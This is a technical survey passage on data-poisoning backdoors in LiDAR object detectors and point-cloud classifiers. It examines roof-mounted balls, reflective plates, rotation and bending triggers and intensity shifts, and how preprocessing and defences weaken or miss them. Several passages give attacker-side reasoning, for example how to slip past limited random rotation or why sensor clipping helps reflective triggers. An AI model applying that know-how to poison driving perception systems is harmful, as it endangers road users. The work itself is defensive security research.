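Attacks on driving detectors usually place the trigger well above the road, for reasons unrelated to ground removal. Zhang and colleagues chose the car's roof because an attacker can easily put an object there, in clear view of the scanner. To find the best spot on the roof, they calculated where a ball would most change the features that a stand-in detector computes for the car. They then deleted the car's box from the training labels, so the network learned to ignore any car with the trigger.

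The attack's main target was PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above. With 14% of the KITTI training scenes altered, a ball of radius 0.2 metres hid 71% of cars and one of 0.4 metres hid 92%. The same balls hid 53% and 74% when placed at random positions on the roof.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on a road, which few other researchers have done. They drove a car with a 64-beam scanner toward a parked sedan, from 30 metres away to five. An exercise ball on the sedan's roof hid the sedan from the detector in 97% of 130 scans, and a cargo bag did so in 96% of 187. These triggers passed through a real sensor and the detector's own input steps, but the researchers mention no ground or weather filter. The only defence they tested added training scenes in which cars carried harmless objects on their roofs and kept their bounding-box labels. It cut the cargo bag's success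 rate from 94% to 77%, or to 72% when all the added objects were box-shaped like the bag.

Chaturvedi and colleagues put a reflective plate, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, on the rear window. Glass returns few points, so the plate stands out. It is also about a metre above the road, too high for any of the ground cuts described earlier to remove.

A trigger on the road surface would be the most likely to be removed. A flat sheet or a patch of reflective paint lies within a centimetre or so of the fitted plane, so all of these methods should delete it completely, however bright it is. The same sheet on a car's roof is just as flat and level, but too high to be mistaken for road. In doubtful cases, Lodhi and Hertzberg do not count a surface as ground if it is more than 0.3 metres above the lowest ground nearby or has another structure directly beneath it.

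The effect of these filters on *BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) is harder to predict. Parsons and Li describe it as making small changes directly to the raw cloud, without relying on a particular trigger shape. Neither they nor Chaturvedi and colleagues mention any test of it with ground, range or weather filters. Ground removal could delete only the changes near the road.

Chaturvedi and colleagues re-ran the methods from *BadLiDet* and from Zhang and colleagues in physical tests, but used their own plate as the trigger for both. They measured success by how much the reported boxes shrank. *BadLiDet* scored 40% to 50% on three detectors and the other method 34% to 43%. Because neither method used its original trigger, these scores are weak evidence of how a ball on a roof would perform.

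### Range and height limits

A range limit keeps only the points inside a fixed box around the sensor. OpenMMLab's settings for PointPillars on KITTI keep points from 0 to 69.12 metres ahead, up to 39.68 metres to either side, and from 3 metres below the scanner to 1 metre above it. The scanner is 1.72 metres above the road, so the box extends from 1.28 metres below the road to 2.72 metres above it and does not remove the ground.

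Lang and colleagues used a smaller box for pedestrians and cyclists. It extends 48 metres ahead and 20 metres to either side, and its top is half a metre above the scanner, or 2.22 metres above the road.

The horizontal limits give little protection. A trigger 80 metres ahead is outside the box, but so is the car carrying it, which the detector could not have reported anyway. The height limit, however, can remove a trigger and leave its carrier. A small balloon floating half a metre above the head of a 1.75-metre pedestrian starts 2.25 metres above the ground, just outside the smaller box but inside the larger one.

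The table shows how the larger box and a ground cut at 0.2 metres affect several triggers, assuming a flat road, a car 1.5 metres high and a van 2.2 metres high.

| Trigger | Height above the road | Lost to the ground cut | Lost to the height limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.4 m on a car's roof | 1.5 to 2.3 m | None | None |
| Ball of radius 0.4 m on a van's roof | 2.2 to 3.0 m | None | About 30% |
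| Plate on a car's rear window | About 1.0 to 1.3 m | None | None |
| Evenly filled sphere of radius 1 m on the road | 0 to 2 m | 3% | None |
| Evenly filled sphere of radius 0.2 m on the road | 0 to 0.4 m | 50% | None |
| Flat sheet on the road | 0 m | All | None |

Hills change these results because the box is fixed to the scanner. If the road ahead climbs by 2%, a car 60 metres away stands 1.2 metres higher than the recording car. The ball on its roof then starts at 2.7 metres and is almost entirely outside the box, while the car is still inside, so the detector would receive what looks like an ordinary car. This limit would rarely affect an attacker who needs the trigger to work only at short distances, as in the road tests by Zhang and colleagues.

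Software also discards returns from very close to the sensor, which mostly come from the car itself. In *You Can't See Me*, a LiDAR spoofing study from USENIX Security 2023, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited this by firing laser pulses at the scanner so that fake nearby points replaced the genuine ones from an obstacle. The near-range filter then deleted the fake points, leaving no trace of the obstacle in the cloud.

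### Filters for snow and rain

Snowflakes and raindrops usually appear as isolated points near the sensor. Radius outlier removal can delete them, but with a fixed radius it also deletes distant objects, whose points are sparse. Dynamic radius outlier removal, which Charron, Phillips and Waslander introduced in 2018, solves this by letting the radius grow with distance. For a point at horizontal distance d, the radius is

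β × α × d

where α is the angle between neighbouring laser measurements, in radians, and β is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. Very close to the sensor, a fixed minimum radius applies instead.

With KITTI's horizontal angle of 0.18 degrees and β = 3, the radius is 9 centimetres at 10 metres and 38 centimetres at 40 metres. The spacing between points on an upright surface grows at the same rate, so a point in the middle of a large surface has roughly 15 neighbours at any distance, while a snowflake has few or none.

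A compact trigger passes the filter if it returns enough points. If the filter requires each point to have three neighbours, a trigger standing alone needs at least four points close together. At KITTI's resolution, a ball of radius 0.4 metres returns at least four points out to about 75 metres, a ball of radius 0.2 metres out to about 38 metres, and the plate from the rear window out to about 26 metres. On a vehicle, the trigger should pass at longer distances because nearby points on the bodywork also count as neighbours. Unlike statistical outlier removal, this filter does not remove points from distant objects just because they are sparse, which helps the attacker as well as the engineer.

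Parsons and Li's digital trigger would pass almost automatically, because the copying leaves every point with three neighbours a few millimetres away.

Low-intensity outlier removal, which Park, Park and Kim introduced in 2020, uses the fact that snow usually reflects laser light weakly. It marks every point whose intensity is below a threshold, then restores the marked points that have enough neighbours. The filter therefore keeps bright points even if they are isolated, and deletes a trigger only if its points are both dim and scattered.

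Parsons and Li give their trigger points intensities between 0.5 and 1 on KITTI's scale from 0 to 1, so a filter threshold of 0.2, for example, would mark none of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues' plate is bright by design and should pass for the same reason. A dark exercise ball might fall below the threshold, but its points are close enough together for the second step to restore them. Among the attacks discussed here, *BadLiDet* might be the most vulnerable to weather filters, if its small changes amount to scattered, weak points.

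Real rain could also weaken the trigger itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that their plate would stay bright because water runs off its titanium dioxide paint, but they report no separate results for a wet plate. This may not hold, because titanium dioxide can attract water under ultraviolet light and a paint's behaviour also depends on its other ingredients. If water dimmed the plate, the low-intensity filter might mark its points, but at close range they would still have enough neighbours to be restored.

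## Triggers that bend or rotate the whole object

Outlier filters, weather filters and ground removal all delete points. An attacker can evade them by rotating or bending the whole object instead of adding points, so that the trigger lies in the positions of all the object's points. When Gao and colleagues ran an outlier filter during training, a trigger that rotated objects by ten degrees succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% without the filter.

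### Rotation triggers

Li and colleagues introduced this rotation trigger for datasets whose objects all face the same way. In such data, a chair turned slightly about one axis is unusual enough for a network to learn the rotation as a trigger. Turning objects by about five degrees produced a high attack success rate.

Rotating an object does not change which points an outlier filter deletes, for any choice of k and α. Rotation preserves the distance between any two points, so every point keeps the same neighbours and the same neighbour distance. The mean and standard deviation of those distances also stay the same, and so does the filter's threshold.

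Randomly rotating objects during training can make the ten-degree trigger much less effective if the angles are large enough. Gao and colleagues trained networks on data with this trigger while turning each training object by a random angle. The trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time with random angles of up to 10 degrees, 11.7% with angles of up to 20, and 3.4% with angles of up to 360.

The jump between 10 and 20 degrees makes sense if the random angle starts at zero. With a limit of 10, correctly labelled objects cover 0 to 10 degrees and poisoned objects, which the trigger has already turned by 10 degrees, cover 10 to 20, so the network can still separate the two groups. With a limit of 20, correctly labelled objects cover 0 to 20 degrees and poisoned ones 10 to 30. At a poisoning rate of 10%, correctly labelled objects are about nine times as common in the shared range, so a ten-degree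 turn no longer predicts the attacker's label.

A random change generally defeats a trigger when it makes the same change to clean data as the trigger does. Bian, Tian and Liu (2024), in *iBA*, call this benign guidance and distinguish it from trigger damage, in which a processing step spoils the trigger's pattern. Random rotation hardly affects a ball trigger, for example, because rotating a clean chair does not add a ball to it.

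It also suggests how an attacker might get around random rotation over a limited range. If the poisoned data uses a 10-degree turn and random rotation adds up to 20 degrees, only poisoned objects appear between 20 and 30 degrees, so a 25-degree turn might activate the backdoor. Only random angles over the full circle leave no such gap. None of the experiments described here tests this attack.

Other researchers got very different results with a limit of ten degrees. Bian and colleagues measured a success rate of 0%, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, measured 7.7%. The direction of the turn may be one reason. If the software rotates objects up to ten degrees either way, clean objects cover −10 to 10 degrees and poisoned ones 0 to 20, so half of each range overlaps. The networks also differed, and Bian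 and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the data.

Random rotation about more axes can be a weaker defense. When Feng and colleagues rotated objects by up to ten degrees about all three axes, the trigger's success rate was 30.5%, four times the rate with rotation about one axis. Random rotations about three axes seldom combine into a rotation about just one of them, so fewer clean objects resembled the poisoned ones. Bian and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% in both cases.

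Street data may already contain clean examples with rotations like the trigger's. Cars and pedestrians face many directions, so a turn about the vertical axis is less unusual than among aligned computer models. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* reports lower success for the rotation trigger on KITTI objects than on ModelNet10 for all six networks tested, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A car tilted upwards by ten degrees would be rarer, because few roads are that steep.

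### Bending instead of turning

Gao and colleagues designed their attack, IRBA, so that ordinary random changes would not reproduce it. They borrowed a method from *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations (2021)*, which bends and twists training objects to make networks more accurate.

The method picks 16 anchor points spread across the object. For each anchor, it makes a copy of the whole object, turned by five degrees about each of the three axes and enlarged fivefold around that anchor. Each point then has 16 new positions, one per copy. Its final position is their average, weighted toward the copies made around nearby anchors.

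Because IRBA uses the same rotation R and scaling factor s at every anchor, the result simplifies to

x′ = a(x) + sR(x − a(x))

where a(x) is the weighted average position of the anchors, as weighted for the point x. Each point turns about its own centre and moves away from it. Neighbouring points have almost the same centre and move almost together, while points at opposite ends of a table have different centres, so a straight edge becomes a curve. If all anchors counted equally everywhere, a(x) would be the same for every point. The object would then only turn and grow, and rescaling it to a standard size would leave an ordinary rotation trigger.

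A trigger that smoothly bends the object changes the spacing between neighbouring points gradually, so it should leave few isolated points for an outlier filter to remove. Even if the filter deletes 100 of 1,024 points, the other 924 still follow the bend.

Ordinary random augmentations rarely bend clean objects this way. Rotating, shifting or evenly scaling an object keeps its straight edges straight. Jitter moves each point by a small random amount, so it could bend an edge only if hundreds of independent movements happened to form a curve. Dropout deletes points without moving any. Training with all of these therefore includes few correctly labelled objects that look like IRBA's.

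### Adding the steps one after another

Gao and colleagues added seven steps to training, one at a time, using PointNet++ and ModelNet10. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* repeats the sequence with PointNet on KITTI objects and includes MirrorAttack, an early version of the attack in *iBA*. MirrorAttack passes an object through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds it. The rebuilt copy's slight distortions and grid-like texture serve as the trigger.

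The table gives attack success rates. Each row keeps all the steps above it.

| Step added | Rotation trigger, ModelNet10 | IRBA, ModelNet10 | Rotation trigger, KITTI | IRBA, KITTI | MirrorAttack, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 98.1% | 62.8% | 74.3% | 86.1% |
| Outlier removal | 98.6% | 97.2% | 61.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| Rotation up to 20° about one axis | 8.4% | 96.6% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 75.9% |
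| Rotation up to 360° about three axes | 13.7% | 72.4% | 1.3% | 50.3% | 11.1% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.5% | 63.1% | 0.9% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Shift of up to 0.1 | 9.9% | 60.4% | 1.2% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 10.3% | 52.1% | 1.0% | 39.7% | 10.7% |
| Jitter | 9.1% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The first two steps barely reduced IRBA's success. With outlier removal and small rotations, it succeeded between 73% and 99% of the time across four networks and three datasets, while the rotation trigger never exceeded 15%. But all seven steps together halved IRBA's success on ModelNet10 and cut it by more than two thirds on KITTI, where only the trigger in reflected intensity kept nearly all of its success.

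Rotation about all three axes weakened the attacks most. Objects then appear upside down and on their sides, so the network has to recognise the distortion in every orientation from the same few poisoned examples. MirrorAttack lost 65 percentage points at this step. Jitter also lowered IRBA's result on KITTI by 18 points, but the researchers added the steps in only one order, so jitter might have a smaller effect on its own.

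Attacks appear much more successful when preprocessing steps are tested one at a time. Bian and colleagues tested each step separately with DGCNN on ModelNet10, and their attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. This is consistent with the 3.8% on KITTI because the test conditions differed in almost every way. Their rotations went up to ten degrees instead of 360, and their scaling stayed within 5% of the original size. Their attack also works less well on PointNet, succeeding 81% of the time on ModelNet10 even without preprocessing. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of their strength. Nobody seems to have tested MirrorAttack with full three-axis rotation alone, which might account for most of its drop in success.

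At lower poisoning rates, even a single step can weaken IRBA. Bian and colleagues found that with 2% of the data poisoned, rotations of up to ten degrees about three axes reduced its success rate from 82% to 54%. Feng and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the data and used a different network and dataset, found a drop only from 98% to 93%.

The full combination reduces clean accuracy. On KITTI, adding full three-axis rotation lowered it from 85.3% to 80.4% for the network attacked with IRBA, and the other networks in the comparison lost about as much or more. Engineers also have little reason to train a driving system on upside-down objects, but if they use only small rotations about one axis, IRBA still succeeds about 71% of the time.

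### Defenders who know the method

IRBA's distortion comes from a published method for varying training data, so a defender could bend the clean objects too. Gao and colleagues tested a defender who knows the method but not the attacker's settings, and who picks the angle, scaling, number of anchors and reach of each anchor at random. IRBA still succeeded 55.4% to 90.9% of the time, depending on the ranges these settings were drawn from. This partial defence did little harm to clean accuracy, which stayed between 91.7% and 93.3%.

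The defender's ranges mattered in much the same way as for rotation. The attacker used angles of five degrees and a scaling factor of five. When the defender's limits were also five degrees and a factor of five, the attacker's settings lay at the edge of the range, and attack success stayed above 81%. When both limits rose to ten, attack success fell to between 55% and 80%. The number of anchors fits this pattern less well, because the attacker used 16 but the defence worked best with at most eight. Fewer anchors bend objects more, so strong distortions in clean data may help even when they do not exactly copy the trigger.

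IRBA succeeded at least 89% of the time against a weaker version of the defence that gave every anchor equal weight. This is because equal weights in the formula above keep straight edges straight, so the defender never produces the bends that the network has learned.

Bian and colleagues instead rebuilt every training object with an autoencoder that forms shapes by removing noise step by step. This reduced the attack success rate to 2.8% for the rotation trigger, 6.5% for IRBA and 21.6% for their own attack, while clean accuracy stayed above 93%. The results suggest that rebuilding damaged the triggers, since the rebuilt objects need not reproduce any of the three. However, the researchers trained the autoencoder on clean objects, which a defender with only a poisoned dataset might not have.

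Knowing the exact attack did not give the best overall result. Rebuilding the data with the attacker's autoencoder cut the attack success rate to 2.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%. When the defender mistook the attack for IRBA and bent the data to match, the attack success rate was still 96.9%.

### Distortions hidden in complex patches

An attacker could respond to preprocessing by bending objects more. Without preprocessing, IRBA's success rate exceeded 99% at larger angles and scaling factors, but the distortion became more obvious. Even at ordinary strength, the bend may be easy to see beside the original. Twenty people who saw clean and poisoned objects mixed together rated how likely it was that each object had been altered, and IRBA scored 2.2 out of 5. In the study by Feng and colleagues, whose participants also saw a clean reference, IRBA scored 4.05.

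Feng and colleagues therefore confine the distortion to areas where people are less likely to notice it. They divide the cloud into 32 overlapping patches of 32 points, score each patch by how unevenly its surface curves, and alter the 16 most complex. In a vase of flowers, for instance, the attack changes the flowers but not the smooth vase. Within each selected patch, it adjusts a mix of broad and fine variations in the points' positions. The attack moves about 44% of the cloud's points and scored 1.53 in the visibility study.

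On PointNet++ and ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time without preprocessing. With each of six random changes applied alone, the success rate was between 95.0% and 98.3%, and it was lowest with jitter. With an outlier filter using k = 60 and a threshold of half a standard deviation, the rate was 97.4%. This filter is strict and would delete about 31% of points if neighbour distances followed a normal distribution. It ran only after training, and it probably processed only the triggered inputs, because the reported clean accuracies are identical with and without it for all five attacks in the comparison.

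The attacker behind these figures controls the whole training process and adjusts the trigger and the network in turn, a large advantage over IRBA's attacker, who only supplies poisoned data. Fan, He and colleagues (2024) had already trained a network and a whole-object trigger together in this way in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain*, and their attack kept at least 91.7% success in the same tests. Feng and colleagues do not report results for all the steps combined, the condition under which IRBA and MirrorAttack lost most of their success.

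### Sampling and voxel size

Sampling thins a bent object without straightening it, because each remaining point keeps its new position. With random sampling in training, IRBA succeeded 96.7% of the time and the rotation trigger 97.3%. IRBA's success rate was 98.3% against DUP-Net, which fills in points after filtering. Random sampling, outlier removal and small rotations together reduced that rate to 81.1%, which again suggests that the steps have more effect in combination.

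Voxel downsampling should have little effect on broad bends but flatten fine ripples, because it averages the points in each cell. For a regular ripple in a flat surface, with wavelength λ and cells of width c, averaging keeps this share of the ripple's height:

sin(πc/λ) / (πc/λ)

On an object that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, cells 0.1 wide keep 98% of a wave one unit long, 64% of a wave 0.2 long and nothing of a wave 0.1 long. Bian and colleagues found that IRBA mostly changes broad features, while their own attack mostly changes medium-sized ones, so coarse cells should weaken their attack before IRBA. The patch attack may also be vulnerable, since each patch on such an object would be only about 0.4 wide. A rotation should survive easily because the cell averages turn with the object. These predictions are based on calculations, and the attacks in this section have been tested on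 object classifiers, not on driving detectors that use grids.

The arrangement of points on the surface can also be part of a trigger. Bian and colleagues turned their poisoned objects into continuous surfaces and sampled 1,024 new points evenly from each, as a handheld scanner might. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1%, although the new points still followed the distorted shape. Farthest-point sampling and voxel downsampling also even out the spacing between points, so they might remove part of the trigger too.

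Sampling ten horizontal layers instead, to imitate a LiDAR, gave an attack success rate of 89.9% but reduced clean accuracy to 41.5%. A network that misclassifies most clean objects may predict the attacker's target class for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the 89.9% is weak evidence that the attack would survive a real scan.

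## Triggers in reflected intensity and other point features

Nearly all outlier filters, samplers and voxel grids process points using only their coordinates. An attacker can therefore get a trigger past them by changing only other values, such as reflected intensity or surface normals. Filters that remove snow by its low intensity are an exception.

Few studies examine triggers in reflected intensity or other point features. In its overview of attacks, *Information Blackhole* lists only SRBA, from *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, as leaving coordinates unchanged. The reflective plate that Chaturvedi and colleagues put on a car's rear window is a mixed case because it adds points as well as brightness.

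### How preprocessing changes a shift in intensity

Suppose a cloud has n points and an attacker adds the same amount s to the intensity of w of them. The total rises by ws, so the average rises by

s × w / n

Adding 0.2 to one feature of 256 out of 1,024 points, for example, raises that feature's average by 0.05. Random sampling hardly changes this trigger because, on average, it keeps shifted and unshifted points in the same proportion. If it keeps 512 points, about 128 of them are shifted, and the average is still about 0.05 too high, give or take 0.003.

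Voxel downsampling dilutes the individual shifts. If a cell contains four points and one of them is 0.2 too bright, the single point that replaces them is 0.05 too bright. The average over the whole cloud still rises by 0.05 if every cell holds the same number of points, and by roughly that much if the shifted points are scattered at random. But the pattern changes from a quarter of the points being much too bright to all of them being slightly too bright. A network trained without the same downsampling might not recognise the diluted trigger.

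Some downsampling software can also discard the extra values. Point Cloud Library has a setting to downsample either every value or only the coordinates. ROS, a widely used robotics system, documents a filter in *VoxelGrid 8h source* that averages the extra values by default but can drop them instead. An engineer who drops them to save memory would remove an intensity trigger without knowing it was there.

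### A shift spread across the object

SRBA works much like the example above. The attacker picks w points spread across the object, adds the same shift to each one's intensity or surface normal, and then clips the intensities or rescales the normals to keep them in the valid range. The network can learn the shift because objects of one class tend to have similar intensities or normals, so a poisoned object stands out from its class.

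The attacker chooses the shift by training a stand-in network for a few epochs and searching for a value that works well without being large. Most of 50 randomly chosen shifts also worked, so the search is often unnecessary. Shifting only 100 points in each cloud gave a success rate of about 80%.

On KITTI objects with PointNet, SRBA succeeded 98.68% of the time without preprocessing and 99.57% with all seven steps that weakened the bending and rotation triggers. This is expected, because outlier removal and dropout only delete points and the other five steps only move them, so the remaining points keep their intensity. The slight rise may be chance, or the network may have relied more on intensity because random rotations made shapes harder to learn, which would also explain why clean accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.41%.

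SRBA had a success rate of 99.16% when the outlier filter was applied alone. It selects its points by farthest-point sampling, which favours isolated points, and an outlier filter deletes those first, but any resulting effect was too small to matter.

Triggers in surface normals may be less reliable than triggers in intensity. Software that rotates an object should rotate its normals too, so a fixed shift in the normals would point in a different direction in every training cloud. The network might still learn the trigger from the length of the average normal. That length is nearly zero for a closed, evenly sampled surface, and the shift increases it by an amount that rotation doesn't change.

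SRBA also evades STRIP, a detection method that overlays clean objects on an input and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. A ball trigger keeps working under the overlay, so STRIP detects it. SRBA's trigger is very robust to geometric steps, but it stops working under the overlay, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean object. This may be partly because adding an equal number of clean points would halve the average shift.

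### Adding noise to the features

A defender who knows about SRBA but not the size of the shift or the number of shifted points can add random noise to the intensities or normals. In tests where noise was added only to new inputs, attack success and clean accuracy varied widely over 100 repeats, and the defence worked only when the noise happened to roughly cancel the attacker's shift.

Adding noise during training gave steadier results. The table shows attack success rates for PointNet.

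| Points shifted, out of 1,024 | Rise in the average, as a share of s | ModelNet10 (normals) | KITTI (intensity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 73.35% | 83.19% |
| 400 | 39% | 76.90% | 83.82% |
| 600 | 59% | 81.68% | 83.63% |
| 800 | 78% | 81.80% | 84.43% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 39.28% | 32.86% |

The last row is surprising because, without noise, the attack works better the more points it shifts. The result makes sense if the noise is one random value shared by all the points in a cloud. The paper's wording is unclear on this, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per point would mostly cancel out. It would move the average of 1,024 points by only about 0.003, so a shift of the whole cloud should have survived best.

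A shared random value makes some clean clouds uniformly brighter or darker, which is exactly what the trigger does when it shifts every point. The network then sees many correctly labelled objects with the same change, just as it does when random rotation defeats a rotation trigger. Shifting only some of the points leaves a second clue, the contrast between shifted and unshifted points in the same cloud. If the attacker picks a share p of the points at random, the variance of the intensities rises on average by

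s² × p × (1 − p)

This is zero when p = 1 and positive for any partial shift. Adding the same amount to every point leaves the variance unchanged, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a partial shift.

The researchers' conclusion that the defence is ineffective is fair for an attacker who shifts only some of the points, which any attacker can do. It is too broad for the whole-cloud version, whose success rate fell by well over half while clean accuracy stayed close to its usual level. The partial shifts probably became less effective too, since SRBA succeeded about 99% of the time on both datasets in the main experiments. It is unclear how much the defence weakened the smallest trigger, which may have been less effective even without noise.

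The result also suggests a better defence, which nobody seems to have tested. A defender could shift the intensity of a random subset of points in each clean training cloud by a random amount, so that contrast within a cloud no longer predicts the attacker's label. These shifts would have to be about as large as the trigger's, and the network might then learn less from real differences in intensity.

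How an attacker produced the shift in the real world would also matter. SRBA edits stored data, and its researchers did not build a physical version. A pedestrian in a reflective coat would come closest to the whole-cloud shift, which noise weakens most. Reflective spots on part of the coat would be closer to a partial shift.

### A reflective plate in real recordings

Chaturvedi and colleagues built a physical trigger for their attack, MOBA. It is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate coated with titanium dioxide paint. They chose the paint because it scatters laser light in many directions, so the plate stays bright when scanned from an angle.

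They poisoned the training data by adding simulated plates to 15% of it. They calculated each plate's brightness from a standard model of rough surfaces, averaged over all viewing angles because a KITTI scene does not record the angle at which a laser beam would have hit the plate. They also gave distant plates fewer points, as a real scanner would.

They then tested the networks on about 500 recordings of the real plate. In an attack meant to shrink the reported boxes, the success rate was 94.00% on SECOND, 90.23% on PointPillars and 93.87% on VoxelNet, an earlier voxel-based detector. With 5% of the data poisoned instead of 15%, the rate on VoxelNet was 70%.

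Another experiment used MVX-Net, a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images, and varied the brightness of the simulated plates while the real plate stayed the same.

| Intensity of the simulated plates in training | Success with the real plate |
|---|---|
| Calculated from the surface model | 95.91% |
| Random | 91.83% |
| None | 81.63% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79.59% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 49, which suggests a test set of only 49 recordings. If so, the results for calculated and random intensity differ by two recordings, and those for calculated and no intensity differ by seven.

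"None" describes only the simulated plates. The network still received intensity for everything else, including the real plate, so the 81.63% does not measure how well the plate would work against a detector without an intensity channel. But a network trained without bright plates in its poisoned data still responded to one most of the time, so it had probably learned the plate's position and shape. The result with random intensity also suggests this, since no particular brightness could have served as the trigger. A detector without intensity would still receive the plate's points, so discarding the channel would probably weaken MOBA without stopping it.

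Tests with other materials suggest that reflectivity matters more than this. Copper plates succeeded 78.43% of the time and aluminium ones 37.25%, while paper versions with a similar appearance succeeded between 46% and 51% of the time. However, a poor reflector can return fewer points as well as dimmer ones, so these tests do not separate the effect of intensity from that of geometry. Aluminium did worse than paper even though it ranked second in the researchers' scoring of materials, perhaps because smooth metal reflects most of the light away from the scanner, like a mirror. Training a detector without intensity and running it on the same recordings would settle the question, but Chaturvedi and colleagues report no such test.

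They don't report a test with an outlier filter either, but nearby points on the car's bodywork should help the plate pass one, as with the weather filters. They trained with random transformations and point sampling, but didn't compare the results with training that left these out.

### Clipping and normalising intensity

Clipping replaces every intensity above a limit with the limit. A very bright plate then looks like any other bright surface, but it is still bright. Clipping doesn't change a shift that stays below the limit. For example, if an attacker raises a coat's intensity from 0.2 to 0.4, a limit of 0.9 changes neither value. A limit low enough to affect this shift would also erase real differences between materials.

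LiDAR sensors already clip the strongest returns. Parsons and Li point out that this helps an attacker, because reflectors only need to be bright enough to reach the sensor's maximum rather than match an exact value. They also considered searching the training data for compact patches at maximum intensity, but rejected the idea because ordinary traffic signs produce such patches throughout KITTI.

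Normalising intensity by subtracting a cloud's average from every point removes a shift applied to the whole cloud, unless clipping has already distorted it. If only some points are shifted, the contrast between them and the rest remains. In the example with 256 of 1,024 points shifted by 0.2, the shifted points end up 0.15 higher than they would in a clean cloud and the others 0.05 lower, so the gap between them is still 0.2.

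Histogram equalisation, which spreads values out roughly by rank, has the same limitation. Shifting every point's intensity by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but shifting only some points moves them up or down in it. *MinkUNeXt-SI* (2025), a paper on a place recognition network, uses equalisation to scale intensities to between 0 and 1, because raw values run up to 255, 3,000 or even 4,000 depending on the sensor.

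Normalising has even less effect in a driving scene. Raising the intensity of 200 points on a pedestrian by 0.2 changes the average of a 100,000-point scene by only 0.0004, so subtracting that average removes almost none of the increase. Removing it would require normalising each object separately, but the detector has to run first to locate the objects.

Correcting intensity for physical effects could even help the attacker. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) describes methods that reduce the influence of distance and viewing angle on intensity, to make each material look the same from wherever it is scanned. This would also make a reflective trigger look more consistent.

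### Discarding intensity

Removing intensity in both training and use would eliminate SRBA's intensity trigger, because a triggered object would then be identical to the clean one. The false labels in the poisoned data would remain and could still lower accuracy. A model can still use surface normals if software replaces the supplied ones with new estimates from the coordinates, which SRBA does not change, but software cannot recover intensity this way.

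Removing intensity only after training lowers detection accuracy. In *Efficient LiDAR Reflectance Compression via Scanning Serialization*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2025) tested intensity-trained detectors on KITTI without intensity. The table shows average precision at moderate difficulty, first with intensity and then without it.

| Detector | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 51.4, 14.1 | 62.8, 34.3 | 78.4, 74.2 |
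| SECOND | 51.2, 35.7 | 66.7, 50.6 | 81.6, 78.9 |
| PointRCNN | 55.0, 35.3 | 70.9, 42.5 | 80.5, 77.0 |

Car detection suffers little, but PointPillars loses almost three quarters of its precision on pedestrians. Setting all intensities to zero could also activate the backdoor on ordinary objects if the attacker's trigger lowers intensities instead of raising them, because the zeros could look like the trigger. None of these experiments tests this possibility.

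A detector trained without intensity from the start performs much better. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) compares three detectors, each trained on two datasets with and without intensity. On the dataset used for training, the effect of leaving intensity out ranged from a gain of 0.5 points in mean average precision to a loss of 6.1. On new recordings from Paris, all six combinations of detector and training dataset scored higher without intensity, by 2.0 to 8.4 points, although their scores remained low. Intensity depends partly on the sensor and the place, so a detector that relies on it can be less accurate when either changes. An operator who expects to change sensors may therefore have a reason to drop intensity even if backdoors are not a concern.

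Training can also make a network less dependent on intensity without removing intensity from the input. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), a network that labels individual points lost 73 percentage points of accuracy on cars, measured by overlap with the true labels, when all intensities were set to zero. When the network was trained with adversarially altered examples, it lost 13 percentage points.

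*3DLabelProp* (2025) tests a simpler method, hiding intensity in half of the training scans. On SemanticKITTI, one network scored 61.9 with intensity, 58.6 when trained without it and 61.4 with this method. The same network can then run without intensity on data from other sensors, where it usually did about as well as the version trained without it. This would make it easier for an operator who suspected an intensity trigger to switch the channel off. The method would probably not stop the network from learning the trigger, because half of the poisoned scans would still show it, so the backdoor could work whenever the channel was on.

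## Defences built from filtering and sampling

Each of the steps described so far misses at least one kind of trigger. Several defences combine a filter or sampler with a second technique, such as measuring which points influence the network most or comparing its predictions on many incomplete copies of the cloud. Some work much better than an outlier filter against inserted clusters. However, most tests use single objects and attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind.

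### Refilling the cloud after filtering

After its outlier filter, DUP-Net runs an upsampling network, which adds new points along the remaining surface but does not look for triggers.

Gao and colleagues applied DUP-Net to the ModelNet10 training data for PointNet++, which increased each cloud from 1,024 to 2,048 points. The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy in the last column.

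| Trigger | No preprocessing | Outlier filter alone | DUP-Net | Clean accuracy with DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 100% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 80.6% |
| Ten-degree rotation | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| IRBA (smooth bend) | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |

The filter accounts for almost all of the defence's effect. It probably ran with k = 30, as in the researchers' other tests, since a ten-point ball should pass the filter at DUP-Net's original setting of k = 2. Upsampling does nothing against the rotation or the bend, presumably because the new points follow the surface the network receives. If a ball survived the filter, the upsampling network would probably add points to it.

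Upsampling may interfere with other steps. The outlier filter and small random rotations together cut the rotation trigger's success rate to 8.4%, but the rate rose to 39.5% when DUP-Net was added. Clean accuracy also fell, from 88.8% to 82.8%, so some of the extra successes may be ordinary classification errors.

### Deleting the points that influence the network most

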